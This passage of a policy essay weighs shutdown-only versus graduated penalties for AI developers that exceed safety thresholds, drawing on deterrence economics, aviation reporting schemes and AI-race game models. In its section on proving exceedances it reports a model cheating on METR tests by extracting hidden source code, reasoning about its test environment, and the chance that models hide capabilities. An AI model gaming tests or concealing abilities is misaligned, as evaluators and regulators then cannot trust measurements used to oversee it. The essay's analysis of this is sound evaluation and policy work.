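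Raising the fine to \$10 million a day would make this early release unprofitable if the developer expected the regulator to catch it. The European maximum is already large enough to matter, but it depends on turnover in the previous financial year. A company whose annual revenue had grown from \$10 billion to \$65 billion would face at most \$300 million, less than two days of its current revenue.

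California and New York both cut their maximum fines by 90% before their laws took effect. A supporter of shutdowns could argue that fines large enough to deter a frontier developer don't survive the legislative process. But New York legislators also removed the state's power to seek an injunction, which weakens this argument.

A shutdown does have the advantage that its cost is proportional to the developer's revenue, so legislators would never have to update a dollar figure. A day with no service would cost the developer in this example \$178 million, and would cost a company a thousandth as large \$178,000. If the regulator stopped only one model, which brought in a quarter of the larger company's revenue, each day would still cost about \$45 million, or fifteen times the daily fine in the New York bill.

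### Why a jump in cost works even if its size is wrong

According to Cooter, a sanction usually makes costs jump at the limit. Someone who slightly exceeds it faces the full penalty, whereas someone who buys a little more of a priced good pays only a little more. Cato Institute's *Planning Their Way to Poverty*, a 1985 collection of reviews that includes a summary of his article, explains that this matters because most sanctions are more than large enough to deter most people, so moderate changes in their size have little effect on behavior.

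Suppose a developer could release a model up to ten days before its safeguards are ready. The first day is worth \$10 million to it, the second \$9 million, and so on down to \$1 million for the tenth. If the regulator charges \$4.5 million a day, the developer releases the model six days early. At \$6.5 million a day, it releases the model four days early. Setting the wrong charge can therefore change how long the public is at risk.

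Now suppose the regulator imposes a single sanction for any early release. The developer waits whether the sanction costs it \$60 million or \$600 million, so the regulator could get the size wrong by a factor of ten without changing the developer's behavior. But the sanction does have to exceed \$55 million. At \$50 million, the developer would release the full ten days early, because the sanction would be the same for ten days as for one. Any flat sanction can have this weakness in marginal deterrence.

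Cooter advises officials to use a sanction when they know what people ought to do but can't measure the harm in a particular case, and to set a price when they can measure the harm but don't know how much of the activity is best for society. AI regulators are mostly in the first position. They would struggle to calculate the harm from Harrow's twenty days, but they can be fairly sure that Harrow shouldn't have released the model with a filter that failed its test.

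This supports a large jump in cost at the threshold, but it doesn't show that the jump has to be a shutdown. Cooter treats a penalty as a sanction if it depends on the offender's state of mind. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fines meet that test because the agency punishes willful violations more severely. A fine of 3 percent of turnover for the smallest exceedance would also produce a jump, and it would rise with the company's revenue. The case for a shutdown-only rule needs a further reason why a fine of that size wouldn't be enough.

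### Harms larger than the company

Financial penalties may not deter a company that can't pay them. Lawyers call someone "judgment proof" if they can't pay in full what a court says they owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows how this weakens the incentive to be careful. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with assets of \$100 million is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions in losses, but the utility can lose only \$100 million, so it may build a plant that isn't worth the risk or spend too little on making it safe.

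In Shavell's model, let $x$ be what a company spends on care, $p(x)$ the chance of an accident after that spending, $L$ the loss an accident would cause, and $y$ the company's assets, which are smaller than $L$. Society does best if the company chooses the $x$ that minimizes

$$x + p(x)L.$$

Under strict liability the company has to pay for any accident it causes, however careful it was. But it can't pay more than it has, so if it is indifferent to risk it minimizes

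$$x + p(x)y.$$

Suppose a developer with assets of \$50 billion could cause a loss of \$1 trillion. A \$100 million safeguard would cut the chance of that loss from 0.5 percent to 0.4 percent. The safeguard is worth \$1 billion to society, ten times its cost. It saves the developer only 0.1 percent of \$50 billion, or \$50 million, so the developer would not buy it.

The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, where a company owes nothing if it took proper care. Suppose proper care means buying the safeguard. A developer that doesn't buy it faces a 0.5 percent chance of losing \$50 billion, an expected cost of \$250 million. Buying the safeguard removes that liability for \$100 million, so the developer buys it even though it couldn't pay for the accident. The incentive fails only for developers with assets below \$20 billion, because 0.5 percent of their assets is less than the safeguard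 costs.

Shavell's negligence rule supports a strong objection to the premise. A conditional AI threshold resembles this rule because a developer with the required safeguards owes nothing. A regulator can also fine a developer for exceeding the threshold long before any accident, so the fine needs to exceed only what the developer saves by skipping the safeguards. If skipping a safeguard saves \$100 million and the regulator is certain to find out, any larger fine is enough to make the developer buy it. If the regulator has a 1 in 10 chance of finding out, the fine must exceed \$1 billion, which a company worth \$50 billion can pay.

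The premise is still true of some developers. A startup that adapts an open model might be unable to pay more than \$20 million. A larger company might expect to go bankrupt unless it beats its rivals, and a fine it would pay out of bankruptcy won't worry it much. A regulator can still shut down a model whose developer has no money, provided the developer controls the weights.

Another remedy is to bar companies that can't pay from the market. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that asset requirements can improve decisions about whether to take part in a risky activity and how careful to be, but can also exclude companies that ought to be allowed in, just because they have few assets. Compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken it when they can't. An insurer could check that a pathogen filter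 exists more easily than it could check how carefully a company trains its models. Few insurers would cover a loss of \$1 trillion, so requiring full cover for one could amount to a ban.

### Less to bargain over

Under a graduated scheme, a developer that admits exceeding a threshold can still dispute how serious the exceedance was, how many violations it amounts to, whether anyone knew and how quickly the company corrected it. In the EU, it may also be able to settle the matter by offering commitments. Under a shutdown-only rule, a developer can dispute only whether it exceeded the threshold.

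The bargaining may simply move elsewhere, which would weaken this premise. Cooter's theory predicts that people respond strongly to where the line is, so developers would use their lawyers and lobbyists to influence its wording. They would also dispute the facts. Harrow would have much more reason to fight over whether its model gave "substantial" help if losing meant closing the service. Supreme Beef sued on the day inspectors were due to leave its plant. Even after a shutdown, the company and the regulator would have to agree on what counts as a repair.

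One decent reply is that arguments about the wording of a threshold take place before anyone knows which company will exceed it, and often in public, whereas a penalty is usually negotiated in private with a company that has already broken the rule. Another is that legislators could put the burden of proof on the developer, as Miotti recommends, so that a company that prolonged the dispute would only prolong its own shutdown.

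Even with these replies, the four premises mainly support giving a regulator the power to shut an activity down. To justify shutdown as the *only* sanction, its supporters have to add that officials who can fine a developer will do so when they should shut it down instead. This has happened with mine inspectors, who issued citations for more than thirty years before they first used the tougher rule for repeat violators. But officials with no lesser sanction may do nothing because they are reluctant to shut down a major company, so removing fines might not lead to more shutdowns.

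### Who asks for hard limits on AI

Many people want AI limits that nobody may cross, but none of the proposals below explicitly rejects lesser penalties.

The most prominent demand is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which appeared in September 2025 with Nobel laureates among its signatories. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 to prohibit AI uses or behaviors that are "too dangerous", "with robust enforcement mechanisms". It does not specify whether enforcement means fines, shutdowns or something else.

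Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, a French AI safety researcher who helped to organize the call, has suggested that an international body might verify compliance. He thinks even an arbitrary limit is worth setting, and points out that nuclear and aviation regulators could have set their accident limits ten times higher or lower. But he describes a threshold as a point after which developers must be especially vigilant, add safeguards or even halt development, which is a graduated response with a halt as its last step. Some of his examples are stricter, such as a rule in OpenAI's own framework that requires it to halt further development of a model that can improve itself until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

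Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a Capability Boundary, above which a system "should not be built or deployed under any access regime". Below it, they would give everyone access to the weakest systems, identify the users of stronger ones and restrict the strongest to vetted organizations.

Boddy and Joseph propose a ceiling on agency, meaning how rigid an AI system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal. They want "mandatory hard stops beyond which further development or deployment is prohibited". They also want lower limits for sensitive industries and insurance premiums that rise with agency. These milder measures apply to systems below the ceiling, so they aren't lesser penalties for exceeding it. The ceiling depends on measuring agency inside a model, and they acknowledge that their method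 for doing so still needs testing.

Miotti's main proposal is a global limit on training compute. Only a multinational research body could train a model with more than $10^{24}$ operations; companies could not. That limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold, low enough that many existing models would exceed it. Regulators would also maintain an emergency "kill switch" and practice using it. They could use it if a catastrophe were imminent or if the risk rose above an acceptable threshold, a much easier test to meet than the one in Anthropic's draft bill. Smaller models would face regulation or no new rules, depending on their size.

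ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* comes closest to a shutdown-only rule. It would prohibit superintelligent AI, systems that can escape their designated environment, AI that improves other AI, and any system without a convincing argument that it is safe. If a developer broke a prohibition, the regulator could "take away their licenses, delete their AI systems, and even criminally pursue them". A separate safety board could order a model shut down. The brief doesn't mention fines, but it does allow prosecution, which is a separate sanction from shutdown. The regulator also wouldn't be required to use these powers, so exceeding a threshold would not automatically lead to a shutdown.

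## The argument for graduated penalties

The main argument for graduated penalties is that they give a developer that has slightly exceeded a threshold a reason not to exceed it further. If a slight breach already meant shutdown, the developer would have little more to lose from a serious one. Supporters also expect developers to test more and admit more breaches when the consequences are milder.

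### Keeping a small exceedance small

Marginal deterrence is the incentive for someone already breaking a rule not to break it further. The term comes from *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974), first published in 1970. Stigler wrote that a thief who would lose a hand for taking \$5 might as well take \$5,000. The idea is older than the term. Freakonomics' *Sir Thomas More* mentions the eighteenth-century criminologist Cesare Beccaria, and More warned in *Utopia* that hanging thieves encouraged them to kill their victims.

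Suppose Alder, an invented developer, can gain \$25 million from a small exceedance or \$30 million from a large one. The regulator has a 0.5 chance of catching either, and a shutdown would cost Alder \$40 million. If $G$ is the gain, $p$ the chance of getting caught and $F$ the cost of the sanction, Alder can expect to make

$$G - pF.$$

Under a shutdown-only rule, Alder nets \$5 million from the small exceedance and \$10 million from the large one, so it chooses the large one. If the regulator cuts the penalty for the small exceedance to \$20 million, Alder nets \$15 million from it and chooses it instead.

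Birch would gain \$15 million from a small exceedance and \$16 million from a large one. Under the shutdown-only rule, it complies because either exceedance would lose it money. With the lower penalty, it exceeds the threshold slightly and makes \$5 million after paying the penalty.

| Choice | Gain | Expected result, shutdown-only | Expected result, lower penalty for small exceedances |
|---|---|---|---|
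| Alder, small exceedance | \$25 million | \$5 million | **\$15 million** |
| Alder, large exceedance | \$30 million | **\$10 million** | \$10 million |
| Birch, small exceedance | \$15 million | −\$5 million | **\$5 million** |
| Birch, large exceedance | \$16 million | −\$4 million | −\$4 million |

*Bold marks what each developer chooses. Under the shutdown-only rule, Birch chooses to comply.*

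A lower penalty for small exceedances leads some developers to reduce large exceedances to small ones, but it also tempts some compliant developers to exceed the threshold slightly. If a large exceedance does ten times as much harm as a small one, the lower penalty is worthwhile as long as fewer than nine developers start exceeding the threshold for each one that cuts back. A regulator is unlikely to know that ratio.

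Defenders of shutdown would make it more expensive. If a shutdown cost more than \$60 million, neither developer would gain from any exceedance, and a shutdown could easily cost a frontier developer that much. But the cost needed to deter a developer depends on the chance of getting caught. If that chance were 1 in 10, the shutdown would have to cost Alder more than \$300 million.

Deterrence also depends on how often the regulator shuts down compliant developers by mistake. Suppose a shutdown costs \$70 million and a compliant developer has a 10 percent chance of being shut down. On average, complying then costs Alder \$7 million, while a large exceedance costs it only \$5 million. A shutdown would have to cost more than \$75 million to deter Alder. Stigler similarly argued that convicting innocent people encourages crime because obeying the law then gives less protection from punishment.

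A better reply is that shutdowns don't all cost the same. A shutdown normally lasts until the developer has fixed the problem, which may take longer after a large exceedance. If a shutdown cost Alder \$60 million after a large exceedance and still cost \$40 million after a small one, Alder would choose the small exceedance and Birch would comply, which is better than either result in the table. Stigler also wanted the authorities to pursue bigger offenses harder. If the regulator had a 0.7 chance of catching a large exceedance, that exceedance would be worth only \$2 million to Alder, even if every shutdown cost \$40 million.

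Marginal deterrence is therefore a strong argument against a fixed-length shutdown, and a weaker one against a shutdown that ends when the safeguards work. But repair time doesn't always depend on how serious the violation was. Harrow, the developer that released a model without a working pathogen filter, would need as long to fix the filter after one day of service as after twenty. A daily fine, like the one New York legislators have proposed, would penalize the longer violation more.

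Stigler had a separate reason to go easier on first offenders. Some of them broke the law almost by accident and are unlikely to do it again, so a heavy penalty achieves little. He compared sentencing to statistical sampling, because an authority learns more about a person's tendency to offend the longer it watches. This makes sense for a late safety test, but much less for a release that could help someone start a pandemic, because the regulator can't safely wait for more violations before judging the developer.

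### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known plan for escalating sanctions is the enforcement pyramid, which Ayres and Braithwaite set out in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A regulator starts by explaining the rule and asking the company to comply. If that fails, it moves up through warning letters and civil penalties to criminal penalties, and finally suspends or revokes the company's license. *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) summarizes these steps. The pyramid is wide at the bottom because most cases should end there.

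Ayres and Braithwaite based the pyramid partly on tit-for-tat, a game theory strategy in which a player cooperates until the other side cheats, then retaliates until the other side cooperates again. A regulator usually can't tell in advance whether a company made an honest mistake or is calculating what it can get away with. Punishing a willing company may breed resentment, while reasoning with a cynical one wastes time. By starting gently and escalating if necessary, the regulator finds out which kind of company it is dealing with. Braithwaite, quoted in *Responsive regulation (2)* (2020), thinks the theory became influential because it reconciles evidence that punishment sometimes works and sometimes backfires with similar evidence about persuasion.

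Harrow's regulator might phone about the missed test on 3 March, send a formal warning a week later and then start fining the company. The same sequence would be absurd for the release in June. Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky developed the pyramid further in their 1998 book *Smart Regulation*. They made an exception for irreversible or catastrophic harm, because a regulator can't risk a gentle first step that fails. Defenders of shutdown can fairly say that the worst AI thresholds fall entirely within this exception.

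The pyramid is also hard to test, and few people have tried. The review in *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020) narrowed more than 1,000 journal articles citing the book to 30. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, asked large Australian businesses how competition officials had treated them and how the businesses had reacted. They found little sign that officials escalated and relented in the tit-for-tat way. Where officials did, they found slight evidence that companies behaved better, but none that their attitudes improved. We learn more from this about how rarely regulators follow the pyramid than about whether it would work if they did.

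Braithwaite's own page on *responsive regulation* cites, among other evidence that it is effective, a 2016 review of research on corporate crime by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues. They found that combinations of measures deterred companies more consistently than single ones. This is a reason not to rely on one sanction, but it doesn't show that regulators should start with the mildest measures, since an agency could also combine inspections and advice with an automatic shutdown.

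### Small fines among neighbors

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics, found graduated sanctions in communities that had shared a resource successfully for generations. The cases in her 1990 book *Governing the Commons* include irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines, mountain pastures in Switzerland and village forests in Japan. First-time offenders usually paid very little. In some Japanese villages, guards could demand cash and sake on the spot from anyone they caught cutting plants out of season. Penalties grew for repeat offenders, whom a village could ultimately ostracize or banish.

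Ostrom thought the small first penalty worked partly by reassuring everyone that somebody was watching, since most members were willing to follow the rules as long as others did. It also reminded the offender of the rules without driving away someone who might have had a bad harvest.

This is good evidence that lenient first penalties can coexist with high compliance, but these communities differ from AI developers in most relevant ways. Their members wrote the rules together, saw each other daily and could notice water theft by walking past the canal. Stealing a few buckets of water did no lasting damage. A small fine could embarrass a farmer in front of his neighbors, but a company may simply pay it and continue the violation.

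Like a village, the frontier AI industry has few members, and they watch each other closely. A developer that learned a rival had paid a penalty for skipping a test might worry less about falling behind by running its own. But most of the people at risk when a developer exceeds a threshold are outside the industry, and an AI company has a weaker interest in protecting strangers than Ostrom's farmers had in protecting their own water.

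A graduated system also takes work to run. *From Firms to Computation* (2025), a theoretical paper on institutions that govern humans and AI systems, describes a trade-off in which adaptive sanctions may improve cooperation but take more resources to set up and maintain. The regulator has to keep records, judge how serious each breach was and defend the size of each penalty. A shutdown-only rule would avoid some of this work.

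### Whether a developer would test and report

Suppose a developer discovers that it has exceeded a threshold and a shutdown would cost it \$40 million. If it reports itself, it loses \$40 million for certain. If it says nothing and has a 0.5 chance of getting caught, it loses \$20 million on average. A self-interested developer therefore stays silent. If the regulator charged \$10 million for a reported exceedance and kept the shutdown for a concealed one, reporting would be cheaper. In general, reporting pays when

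$$F_{reported} < p \times F_{concealed}.$$

If both sanctions are the same shutdown, this can't be true unless the regulator is certain to find out.

Under a shutdown-only rule, the developer may prefer not to know whether it has exceeded a threshold. Suppose a test has a 1 in 5 chance of revealing an exceedance. A developer that tests and honestly reports the result expects to lose \$8 million, while one that never tests expects to lose \$4 million. If a reported exceedance instead carries a \$10 million penalty, the expected loss from testing and reporting falls to \$2 million, so the developer tests.

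The aviation industry has taken this problem seriously since a TWA jet hit a mountain in Virginia in December 1974, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach procedure and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The FAA set up a reporting program the next year, but many pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which can't punish pilots, has collected the reports since 1976 and removes the names.

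A pilot who reports a possible violation to NASA within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, though the FAA can still record any violation it finds. The violation must have been unintentional and not involved a crime or an accident, and the pilot must have had no other FAA violation in the previous five years. Pilots and other aviation workers have filed more than two million reports, but it's hard to know how many they would have filed without the protection.

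In 2001 Denmark passed a law that protected air traffic controllers from punishment for most mistakes they reported, and made it an offense not to report them. Reports to the air traffic service rose from 15 the year before to 980 in the first year under the new system. Most of that increase surely came from controllers reporting a larger share of their mistakes. But the law introduced protection, confidentiality and a duty to report together, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the protection alone.

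Companies may respond differently from individuals because a company can report a violation to get leniency. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 planes. Under the FAA's voluntary disclosure program, an airline can avoid a fine if it stops the violation at once. Southwest flew the planes on another 1,451 flights, and an FAA supervisor let it. Six of the 46 had cracks. After the case became public, the FAA proposed a \$10.2 million fine and Southwest settled for \$7.5 million. So a developer that reports itself should get leniency only if someone checks that it has stopped the violation.

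Aviation's protection also covers only punishment, so the FAA can still ground an aircraft if a pilot's report reveals a dangerous fault. If Harrow reported its broken filter, an AI regulator could likewise waive the fine but keep the service off until the filter worked. A developer with billions in revenue would fear the lost sales more than the fine, so waiving the fine might not persuade it to report. The regulator could reduce the loss by shutting down only the affected function, or by letting a developer that reports early switch users to an older model.

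A second answer from defenders of shutdown is to punish concealment separately. If hiding an exceedance brought a \$50 million fine on top of the \$40 million shutdown, staying silent would cost a developer \$45 million on average, compared with \$40 million for reporting. The regulator could also schedule the tests and stop training whenever a developer missed one, so that developers would not benefit from avoiding tests. Reactor operators report faults that may force them to shut down, partly because inspectors work at the plant and an operator could lose its license for hiding a fault. These measures can make a shutdown-only rule compatible with honest reporting, but they need frequent inspections and a penalty other than shutdown for at least one kind of breach.

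### Sanctions in models of an AI race

The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Tom Lenaerts and Francisco Santos have studied sanctions in a mathematical game about AI development. Their basic version appeared in *To regulate or not* (2019). Two developers race to win a large prize $B$, which takes $W$ rounds on average. A developer that plays safe pays a cost each round and moves at speed 1. One that plays unsafe avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed, $s$, but if it wins, a disaster wipes out everything it earned with probability $p_r$. Over time, developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

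When the prize is much larger than the income along the way, two safe developers each earn about $B/2W$ per round. Two unsafe ones finish sooner but may lose everything, so each earns about $(1-p_r)sB/2W$. Safety is better for the pair if

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{s}.$$

But a safe developer always loses to an unsafe one, so safety spreads by itself only at a higher risk,

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}.$$

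If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, these limits are about 33 and 78 percent. Between them is a dilemma zone, where both developers would be better off developing safely but imitation leads them to develop unsafely. Below 33 percent, they are better off taking the risk.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds developers that play safe and give up some of their own speed to slow down an unsafe rival. It compares sanctions of different sizes, but each is a fixed cut in speed that doesn't grow with repeated violations. When the sanction slowed both developers equally, the dilemma zone disappeared only if the cut was at least as large as the unsafe developer's whole speed. A cut that large is effectively a shutdown, and here it also stops the developer that imposes it. Smaller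 cuts removed part of the zone.

The results were much the same when unsafe developers sometimes got caught and lost all their income for that round. That income was tiny compared with the prize, so only a change in developers' speed made much difference. This favors shutdown, at least over small fines, because a developer fined one round's income is still on course to win, while a stop or a production cap would slow it down.

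Strong sanctions could also suppress risk-taking that would have benefited the developers. This happened when punishing took few resources and was very effective, and the chance of disaster was below 33 percent. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. They suggest strong sanctions for technologies known to be dangerous, such as new aircraft, and rewards for safe developers when the risk is unclear. But their measure of social benefit includes only the developers' payoffs. If a disaster could kill people outside the companies, a 30 percent chance of one would hardly justify less regulation.

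Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, tried punishing only developers that had promised to be safe and then broken the promise. Developers could refuse to promise and take risks unpunished, but those willing to commit would then usually play unsafe against them. This gave more safety in the dilemma zone than sanctions alone and avoided most of the over-regulation. When an outside institution punished developers, halving the speed cut reduced over-regulation in the version without commitments, but also did less for safety in the dilemma zone. This is about as close as these papers come to comparing a mild sanction with a severe one. An opt-out would be a bad idea for thresholds that guard against mass death, and California, which similarly holds developers to their own published promises, requires large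 developers to make them.

Other game-theoretic models also support firmness. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), which studies how users decide whether to trust AI developers, weak punishment can let unsafe development persist or even dominate. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes a game in which a low minimum safety standard leads to less safety than no standard. This result concerns standards rather than penalties, but defenders of shutdown could reasonably worry that the mild penalties at the bottom of an enforcement pyramid would have a similar effect.

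It's less clear that real people respond to the size of a sanction as these games predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), online participants played a similar race in pairs for money, with 338 people in the main analysis. Each unsafe choice sped up progress but raised the chance that a winner would lose all their earnings from the task, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. In effect, participants faced a penalty that grew with repeated unsafe choices.

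Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe option. Their rival's last move mattered more. When the two players were level and a participant had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival raised the odds that the participant would play unsafe next by about 80 percent. Participants who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. The experiment is only weak evidence about sanctions, because the researchers found these patterns after their planned tests had failed, and because chance, not a regulator, imposed the penalty. If the findings hold up, they are a problem for both sides, because adjusting a penalty may matter less than convincing a developer that its rivals are obeying the same limit.

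Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, neither of which includes a regulator, explain why that confidence depends on openness. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two firms that each prefer to stop if the other does. If each learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that a longer delay before a firm's internal capabilities become public makes it harder for both firms to hold back. Rules that discourage developers from reporting could therefore make their rivals more reckless too.

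*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also finds that two evenly matched firms may both pause when they are slightly past what safety research can handle, but keep racing when they are far past it, because the pause would have to be longer. If safety research advances a third as fast as the firms can, a lead they built in two years takes four years to close, and the danger continues during the pause. A developer far over a threshold has the least reason to stop voluntarily, so a graduated scheme would need its heaviest sanctions, including shutdown, for large exceedances.

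## How an exceedance by an AI model could be proved

Any penalty requires proof that the developer exceeded a threshold, and reserving shutdown for the largest exceedances also requires measuring their size. For most AI thresholds, proving an exceedance means showing what the model can do, which safeguards protect it and what the developer was doing with it. The last is usually the easiest to prove, because a release is public and internal use leaves records. What the model can do is much harder to prove, partly because developers rarely define their thresholds precisely.

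### How precise the published thresholds are

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0 percent on a criterion it didn't mention and 100 percent if it met the criterion to the highest standard. Firm promises scored better than statements about what a company "may" do. One of two researchers gave each initial score, and two others reviewed all the scores. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

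The frameworks did badly on the parts a regulator would need most. Every developer scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and none defined that risk by both probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm would be unacceptable.

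Eight of the twelve scored 10 percent or less for putting numbers on their risk indicators, which are mostly capability thresholds. They tend to use phrases like "meaningful uplift", which leave as much room for argument as Harrow's "substantial" help. OpenAI is more specific about AI that improves itself. One of its thresholds requires a generational improvement in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. People could still argue about what counts as a generation, and a regulator would have to wait months to confirm the result.

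Standards for safeguards are just as vague. No developer scored above 10 percent for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse. Stelling and colleagues suggest one possible standard, that fewer than 1 percent of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) should succeed. Meta's threshold is difficult to prove for a different reason: it applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so a regulator would need evidence about rival models as well as Meta's.

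These scores measure only what companies wrote, and a precise threshold can still be too high. The researchers all worked at SaferAI, which had helped G42 write the framework that came third. They also scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. Still, a developer that copied the best existing text on every criterion would score 54 percent, which means much of the vagueness is a choice. For risk analysis, the part that includes thresholds, copying the best text would raise the score to only 39 percent. Better drafting can help there, but the field also needs better ways to measure risk.

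### How much a score depends on the method

Even a numerical limit does little to prove an exceedance if the result depends on how someone runs the test. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

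METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the results with cheating counted as success and with those attempts excluded. The last column of the table compares each result with a hypothetical legal limit of 24 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% range | Against a 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Probably under, not certainly |
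| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Probably over, not certainly |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Over, but far outside the range METR trusts |

At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. No way to score the cheating is obviously right, because cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust.

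METR still concluded that the model didn't reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That is a reasonable basis for a judgment, but a court deciding whether to shut down the model would notice that OpenAI had supplied some of the evidence.

The second case involves OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that a model must work out without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports a best score of 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness kept Astra's hidden reasoning between requests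 and condensed long conversations.

Those two scores also come from different reasoning-effort settings, but the settings explain little of the gap. At maximum effort the scores were 62.7 and 98.6 percent, and at low effort they were 17.5 and 98.0 percent. If a regulator had set a limit of 80 percent, Astra would have exceeded it at every setting with one harness but at none with the other.

The games don't test for anything dangerous. ARC Prize regards the two scores as measuring different things. The standard harness compares models on equal terms, while the other shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A safety regulator should care more about the second score, since people who misuse a model may have those features too.

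A developer that wants to look impressive will prefer the higher score. In July, before Astra's release, OpenAI argued for the same two features in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and its launch page for Astra cited 99.9 percent. Readers then compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made the same comparison.

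Developers usually want high scores, but they have a reason to want low ones when a high score could lead to a shutdown. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may encourage companies to produce artificially low risk estimates. A threshold should therefore specify the test harness, the effort setting and how to treat cheating before anyone runs the test.

### What "cannot rule out" proves

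When a tester "cannot rule out" that a model is over a limit, the model may still be more likely under it than over it. Reuters reported that OpenAI used the phrase in August 2026 about whether Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level for hacking. By METR's usual method, GPT-5.6 Sol's most likely time horizon is less than half of the hypothetical 24-hour limit, but the range extends to 40 hours, so METR could not have ruled out an exceedance.

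The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof. A regulator that must prove the model is over 24 hours needs the whole range to be above 24, while a developer that must prove the model is under 24 hours needs the whole range to be below it. With a range of 5 to 40 hours, neither can prove its case, so whoever has the burden loses.

California's Attorney General would have the burden in a suit under SB 53, so "cannot rule out" would not normally be enough for him. But a threshold can be written, by a legislature or by the developer, so that safeguards are due *unless* the developer can rule the capability out. In the notation used earlier, the condition $C \geq C^{*}$ becomes

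$$C_{high} \geq C^{*},$$

where $C_{high}$ is the top of the range that the evidence allows. The regulator would then need to prove only that the developer couldn't exclude the capability and went ahead without the safeguards. An imprecise test would be the developer's problem, which gives it a reason to pay for a better one.

No test can completely rule out a capability, partly because a model might hide what it can do. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about METR's test environment. The rule would need to set an acceptable level of doubt, for example by requiring a 95 percent range that ends below the threshold. Otherwise a developer could never prove that its model was below the threshold, which would then amount to a ban.

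It makes sense for the developer to bear the burden of proof in decisions about adding safeguards or pausing, since both are protective. The regulator should bear it for a fine or a punitive shutdown.

### How many flagged models are really over the limit

Suppose a regulator tests 2,000 models, far more than there are at the frontier, and 1 in 20 is over the limit. The test catches 90 percent of the models that are over and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. It flags 90 of the 100 models that are over, and 190 of the 1,900 that aren't. The chance that a flagged model is really over is

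$$\frac{90}{90 + 190} \approx 32\%.$$

Shutting down every flagged model would therefore shut down about two compliant models for each one over the threshold. The test catches nearly all models over the threshold and wrongly flags only a small share of compliant ones, but compliant models are so much more common that the wrong flags outnumber the correct ones.

A second test helps a lot if it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first test's.

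| | Over the limit | Not over | Share really over |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| Flagged once | 90 | 190 | 32% |
| Flagged twice | 81 | 19 | 81% |

In an ordinary American civil case, the state has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. On these numbers alone, two flags would meet that standard but one wouldn't. Requiring two flags means the regulator misses 19 of the models that are over the threshold instead of 10. A model flagged by the first test but not the second has a 1 in 20 chance of being over, the same as before testing.

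It is difficult to make the two tests independent. Suppose half of the 190 wrongly flagged models were flagged because of a flaw that both tests share, such as counting cheating as success. The second test would flag all 95 of those again, along with about 10 of the other 95, and only about 44 percent of the models flagged twice would actually be over the threshold. Repeating the same test on another day may add very little evidence.

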